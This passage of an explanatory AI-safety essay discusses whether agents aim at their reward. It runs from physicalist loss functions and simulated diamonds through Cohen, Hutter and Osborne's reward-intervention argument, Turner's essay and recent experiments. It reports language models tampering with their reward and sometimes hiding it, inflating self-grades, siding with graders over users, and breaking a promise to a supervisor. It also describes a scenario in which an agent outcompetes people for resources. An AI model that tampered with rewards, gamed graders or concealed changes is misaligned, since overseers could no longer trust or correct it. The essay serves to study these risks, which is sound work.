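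Taylor argues that the encrypted mind would probably be conscious. If the key is beside the computer, the encryption is just another layer of software, and whoever decrypts the result gets everything the mind produced. Moving the key a centimeter away should not end the mind's experience, nor should moving it a light-year away in small steps. Destroying the key at that distance should make no difference either, since this could not change the computer's behavior. The physical world would then contain a mind whose thoughts no physically possible computer could work out from the physical facts in a reasonable time.

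Taylor concludes that either minds go beyond reality, in the sense that nothing real efficiently determines their contents, or reality has more computing power or more information than physics does. The bridge transform avoids this choice because it depends only on whether an output makes a physical difference, not on how hard the output is to find.

To see when a simulation satisfies the goal, suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a coin toss determines whether the output is flipped before a lamp displays it.

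| What the physical state includes | Distance between the two distributions | Is the program running? |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp only | 0 | Possibly not |
| The lamp and a record of the coin toss | 1 | Certainly |

The lamp alone carries no information about the program, because the chance of seeing it lit is 0.5 for either output. If a record of the toss exists anywhere in the universe, the lamp and the record together determine the output. If the physical state describes the whole history of the universe, as Kosoy told Filan it can, it includes the toss even after someone destroys the record.

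Unlike the coin, which hides the output perfectly, homomorphic encryption generally lets anyone with unlimited computing power work out the result from the encrypted data and the public information about the key. The program therefore counts as running even without the key, so a mining robot could satisfy its loss with an encrypted diamond that nobody could ever look at.

Taylor also mentions an old objection to the idea that physical objects run programs, which is that a rock could be running almost anything under a clever enough interpretation. Under the bridge transform, a rock isn't working out chess moves, because it would look the same whatever the best opening move was. This is a reasonable answer, but it relies on the agent's own hypothesis about what the rock depends on.

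### Whether manifest facts are objective

Kosoy and Appel ask whether there is an objective fact about which computations the universe runs. At first it seems there isn't, because the bridge transform counts a program as running whenever the agent is certain of its output. The agent's knowledge therefore appears to determine what the universe is running.

They reply that the agent is part of the universe. Once it has learned that a program outputs 1, its memory physically encodes that fact, so the fact is manifest. A second agent that understands how the first one reasons should agree. They offer this only as a possibility, and leave it to future work to prove that physicalist agents would agree about manifest facts.

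The reply works for knowledge that came from a calculation, but not for a lucky guess. Suppose the designer, without having run the program, makes the robot certain of where every atom of a simulated diamond will be. The robot's memory would contain the same numbers whatever the program's true output was, so nothing in the universe depends on that output. The formalism still counts the program as running because the robot's hypotheses allow no other output. The robot's loss is 0 from the start, so it has no reason to dig.

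A robot without such certainty would gain nothing, by its present standards, from giving it to itself. Kosoy explained to Filan that a physicalist agent in effect chooses its whole policy in advance, using the beliefs it starts with. According to those beliefs, writing a guess into memory leaves the true output uncertain, so the loss stays at 1. Hibbard's agents have much the same protection because they score every plan with their present model.

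By contrast, Kosoy and Appel note that when an agent really learns about mathematics or physics and becomes less uncertain, more computations count as running and its loss goes down. This is often harmless, but it can reward the wrong behavior. For example, the robot with a loss on hidden states could cut its expected loss from 0.4 to 0 by calculating which spots contain diamonds before it digs with its camera covered, even though it would still find a diamond only 60% of the time.

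### Insulated goal-programs

Tamsin Leake's 2022 proposal deliberately uses an agent that values running a program. It divides the problem of building a safe AI into two parts. The first is to build a very capable AI whose only goal is to run a certain program, called the goal-program. The second is to write a goal-program that leads to something good when it runs. The goal-program might contain simulated researchers with unlimited time to solve the remaining problems, or a search for a world worth living in.

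Leake calls the goal-program insulated because the AI's goal is to run it exactly as written, so whoever writes it doesn't have to worry about a superintelligence looking for loopholes inside it. However, the AI would probably convert the whole physical world into computing hardware, which Leake accepts on the condition that people, or at least their values, survive inside the program.

A commenter objected that nobody knows how to build an AI that wants to run a given program. Kosoy replied that, to a first approximation, infra-Bayesian physicalism already shows how, since its loss functions are about which programs should run. Kosoy added that the inhabitants of a simulated utopia would have to be prevented from building a dangerous AI, but thought this achievable.

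Here the AI is supposed to prefer the simulation, so the mining robot's failure no longer counts as cheating. But it still matters what counts as running the goal-program. If the loss depends only on the program's final output, the AI could look for a shortcut to that output and skip the lives that were supposed to lead to it. If the output were something the AI could predict exactly, such as the word "done", the loss would be 0 before anything ran. To prevent this, the loss would have to depend on the intermediate steps too.

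Leake expects the AI to have no reason to spend much computing power on altered versions of the program. If it did have a reason, the monotonicity principle would prevent the original physicalist theory from penalizing the AI for running a version full of suffering, but Ogren's conservative transform could penalize it.

### Two ways to define a diamond

A robot of Hibbard's design gains nothing by simulating a diamond if it correctly matches its specification to the tray, because its model represents the tray and the computer's memory as different things. But a specification that describes only an arrangement of carbon atoms might fit the simulated diamond as well as a real one.

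The physicalist designer avoids the matching step by writing a program for the physics and a test for diamonds within it. Kosoy and Appel point out that defining diamonds by their chemical properties and defining them by their molecular structure might agree in our universe but not in others, and they regard the choice as a matter of convention. Kosoy has described the physicalist approach as declaring computations the correct vocabulary for goals and using the loss constructions to translate into it.

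This seems a poor choice for diamonds, because the designer does more work and gets a robot that would rather simulate diamonds than mine them. Treating a simulated person as equivalent to a real one is easier to defend, but nobody can write the program. Kosoy and Appel suggest that human values refer to a "theory of people" implicit in our brains. An AI would have to learn that theory from its user, and would then face a version of Hibbard's matching problem, with a human brain in place of the mine.

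## 2022 to 2026: Whether trained agents aim at their reward

The robots in the examples so far pursue exactly the function their designer wrote down. Most current AI systems are neural networks, and nobody writes a goal into them. Developers reward some of a network's outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make similar outputs more likely. Any goal the network ends up with comes from this process. That goal may not be to maximize reward, so the network may not have a reward maximizer's incentive to cover its camera.

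### What a reward tells the learner

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced learner would interfere with its reward. Their agent has to infer its goal from what it observes, and they find that it can never separate a message from what the message is about. A large reward might mean that the designer likes something about the world or likes sending large rewards, and no observation can refute the second reading.

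Suppose the mining robot has one hypothesis that its reward depends on the tray and another that it depends on the image that reaches the processor. Both predict the same rewards while the robot digs with a working camera, so years of digging this way leave their relative weights unchanged. They predict different rewards only in the case of the picture.

| What the robot does | Reward if it depends on the tray | Reward if it depends on the image |
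|---|---|---|
| Digs and finds a diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Digs and finds nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Covers the camera | 0 | 1 |

Let q be the probability that the robot gives to the image hypothesis, and N the number of turns it has left. Trying the picture once and then sticking with whatever works better is worth qN + (1 − q) · 0.6(N − 1), while digging every time is worth 0.6N. The robot should therefore try the picture if

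q > 0.6 / (0.4N + 0.6).

With one turn left, the threshold is 0.6, as before. With 100 turns left, it is about 0.015, because the robot risks one turn of digging to learn what earns reward in the other 99. If the picture earns a reward of 1, the robot can reject the tray hypothesis. If an alert operator sends a 0 instead, the robot can still suppose that its reward depends on some signal further along the wire.

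The argument assumes that the agent is at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses, plans its experiments rationally, and does not begin with a strong bias toward the intended hypothesis. It also assumes that testing the alternatives takes few resources, that the agent's possible actions include some way of intervening, and that the agent can outwit the people who would stop it. These assumptions are plausible for a very capable planner with internet access, but not for a robot that can only choose between two drills.

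Demski's hypothesis about labels and the sensor-based candidate that troubled Everitt and Hutter in 2016 closely resemble the image hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues add that the agent has a reason to test it. They expect an agent that succeeds to then secure its reward, and according to the University of Oxford, they conclude that it would outcompete people for resources such as energy. In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter wrote that deploying such an agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

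### Reward as reinforcement

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, disputes the idea that training produces agents that mainly want reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without the reward. He expects few trained agents to be reward optimizers, because reward changes an agent without necessarily making it want reward.

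REINFORCE, one of the algorithms he has in mind, shows why. Suppose a network takes action a in situation s and a reward R follows. The algorithm changes the network's parameters θ by

Δθ = η · R · ∇ log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability the network gave to that action, ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change that would raise the logarithm of this probability fastest, and η is a small step size. The reward only scales the change. The network need not receive it as an input or have any representation of it. If the mining robot finds a diamond after following a seam of quartz, the update strengthens whatever led it to follow the quartz. It does not strengthen thoughts about reward unless the robot was already having them.

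A robot that never covered its camera in training was never rewarded for it, so training has not directly strengthened that behavior. Turner also argues that a robot that already cares about diamonds would choose not to cover its camera once it understood that the resulting rewards would retrain it to stop digging. Hibbard gives much the same reason for avoiding methamphetamine.

Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward, but they require far more exploration than a real agent could survive. Turner accepts that AIXI would wirehead, but he doubts that training produces anything like AIXI. He also rejects the argument that selecting agents for high reward must yield agents that want reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people do not make that their goal. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that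 reliably comes with it, such as finding diamonds.

### Planners, and models that have read about rewards

Turner's argument fits some algorithms better than others. In 2023 he added a note that the essay is about methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust behavior directly without using a model of the world. Critics had pointed to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that searches through possible moves for those likely to win. It is reasonable to say that such a search optimizes reward. A mining robot that plans by predicting its future reward is much closer to Cohen and colleagues' agent than to the agents Turner describes.

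The exploration argument is also weaker for language models. If an agent might stumble on its reward button early in training, Turner advises keeping the button away until the agent can foresee the effects of pressing it. But a language model has learned from text about graders and rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so it may have thoughts about reward from the start, and training can then strengthen them. Turner wrote that he had not yet analyzed this case. He also allowed that training on many kinds of tasks might reinforce thinking about reward on all of them, while reinforcing the habits for solving mazes or writing sonnets only on those particular tasks. Developers now train language models in roughly this way, so his essay gives less reassurance about them than its title suggests.

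### Experiments with exploitable rewards

Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, tested whether a language model that learned mild ways of gaming its training tasks would go on to tamper with its reward. They trained the model on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks, beginning with flattery of users' political views, and then put it in a simulated setting where it could alter its own reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also tried to hide the change. A model without this training never tampered in 100,000 trials. Retraining the model to behave well on the early tasks made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it. The model had not practiced this kind of tampering, so a model can alter its reward even when training has not directly reinforced doing so.

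*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes a more direct test, in which models graded their own work. When the grades determined the reward, the models inflated them without becoming more accurate, especially when summarizing texts. They did not inflate their grades when the reward came from elsewhere. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports similar behavior in four games with built-in loopholes, one involving reward tampering and another self-evaluation. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

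These results can occur without the model aiming at reward. If a high grade leads to a high reward, the algorithm reinforces giving high grades, whether or not the model's reasoning involved reward.

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a small experiment suggesting that a reward can determine only loosely what training produces. For 600 training steps, a model with two billion parameters chose a reward from 0 to 9 for each of its own answers. The algorithm compared each answer with 15 others to the same prompt, so a model that gave everything a 9 would have learned nothing from its ratings. All 60 runs began with the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but the resulting models differed. Some claimed human-like feelings, some produced incoherent text, and one began announcing that its draft deserved full marks. Zhong calls this a toy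 project, and results from such a small model are probably weak evidence of what a capable planner would do if it could choose its own reward.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that always skips difficult software tests may be following a narrow habit without considering its reward. A model that does aim at reward may behave perfectly as long as its grader, the process that scores its outputs, rewards what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how much a model's behavior changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

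They fine-tune two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. For one copy, the documents describe a grader G that rewards some coding style f and another party D, such as users, that prefers the opposite. For the other copy, the preferences are the other way round. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use the style:

R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f).

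A positive difference means that the model follows the grader's preferences over the second party's. The second party is necessary because a model that learned only the grader's preferences might generalize them to users. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the copies have no behavior to imitate.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users, and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on average. The researchers put this down mainly to weak training, since the original model already leaned toward the grader.

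They then tested four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the later versions sided with the grader more than the early ones did, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, how often the model sided with one over the other changed comparatively little, so training had not just made it more responsive to authority in general. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations and less certain on the other two.

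In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Broke the promise, believing the reverse | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even before it learned from any of the documents. The belief that the grader rewards honesty had a larger effect, making the model mostly honest even though leadership supposedly wanted the task finished. Such good behavior could disappear if the model believed that nobody was grading it.

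The method also picked out models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat for reward. On one style choice, the average difference in the grader's favor was 33 points for the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the difference rose only from 2 to 15 points. Højmark and colleagues say this matches Redwood's view that Kimi K2.5 had learned the cheating less deeply.

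This is fairly strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a language model care what its grader rewards, and the effect is larger than Turner's essay led one to expect. In one transcript, the model resembles a reward optimizer as Turner defines it. The user asks for a random odd number, a stray block of text shows that a grader rewards even ones, and the model gives an even one. Højmark and colleagues picked this example because it was striking. But their measure doesn't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks approval for some other purpose, such as avoiding modification. Siding with a grader is also different from interfering with it. A mining robot with this disposition might have a motive to cover its camera with a picture, but it might still dig if it believed that the grader would notice the picture.

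The effect may also depend on the training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried and failed to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Less cheating would not show that a model has stopped seeking reward, because a model that expects its grader to penalize cheating has a reason to avoid it whatever its goal is.

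### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, from evolutionary biology, to track how a trait spreads during training. In its simplest form, the change in the average level of a trait z is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where w is how strongly training reinforces each attempt, w̄ is its average, and Cov(w, z) measures how far the trait and the reinforcement go together.

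Suppose the mining robot thinks about its grader in 10% of its attempts. These attempts earn an average reward of 0.9, the others earn an average of 0.6, and training reinforces attempts in proportion to reward. The overall average reward is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.63, so after one round these attempts make up 0.09/0.63, or about 14%, of the total. After another round, their share is 20%. If both kinds of attempt earned 0.6, the share would stay at 10%.

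The experimenters confirmed the pattern in a simple simulated agent. A trait that tended to accompany good actions spread, even though it was not part of the reward function, and a trait that tended to accompany bad actions declined. A trait could not spread if none of the available actions displayed it, which fits Turner's point that training strengthens only what an agent already does.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research develop a more general framework for measuring such pressures in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). They predict that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. The rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more varied training must be for it to dominate, and the boundary is roughly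 a straight line on a log-log plot.

If the mining robot makes 1,000 successful attempts in one mine, training can reinforce the habit of following quartz 1,000 times. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 different jobs, a habit that helps with only one job is reinforced at most ten times, while working out what the grader checks can help with all 1,000 attempts.

However, working out what the user wants can also help with every job. Variety in tasks therefore favors general strategies over narrow habits, but it doesn't by itself favor reward-seeking over good intentions. Reward-seeking has an advantage on tasks where the grader rewards something the user would not want, so training with better graders should favor it less. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is only one of several related motivations that training could favor equally.

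### Training toward a goal about computations

These experiments concern whether an agent trained on some function comes to pursue that function, which the remedies based on causal diagrams also leave unresolved. None of the experiments tests a loss over computations. The question does not arise in Kosoy and Appel's theory because its agent chooses a policy by calculating with the loss its designer wrote.

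A developer training a robot's neural network toward a physicalist loss would have to score its behavior with some instrument. Suppose a monitor inspects the mine and reports whether the mine has run the computation for a diamond, and the robot receives a reward whenever the report is positive. The robot might come to care about the computation, the report, or digging. All three goals earn the same reward while the monitor works and the robot digs, but a robot that cares about the report has a reason to fake it. Even a robot trained with ordinary camera rewards might come to care about diamonds and not tamper with its camera.
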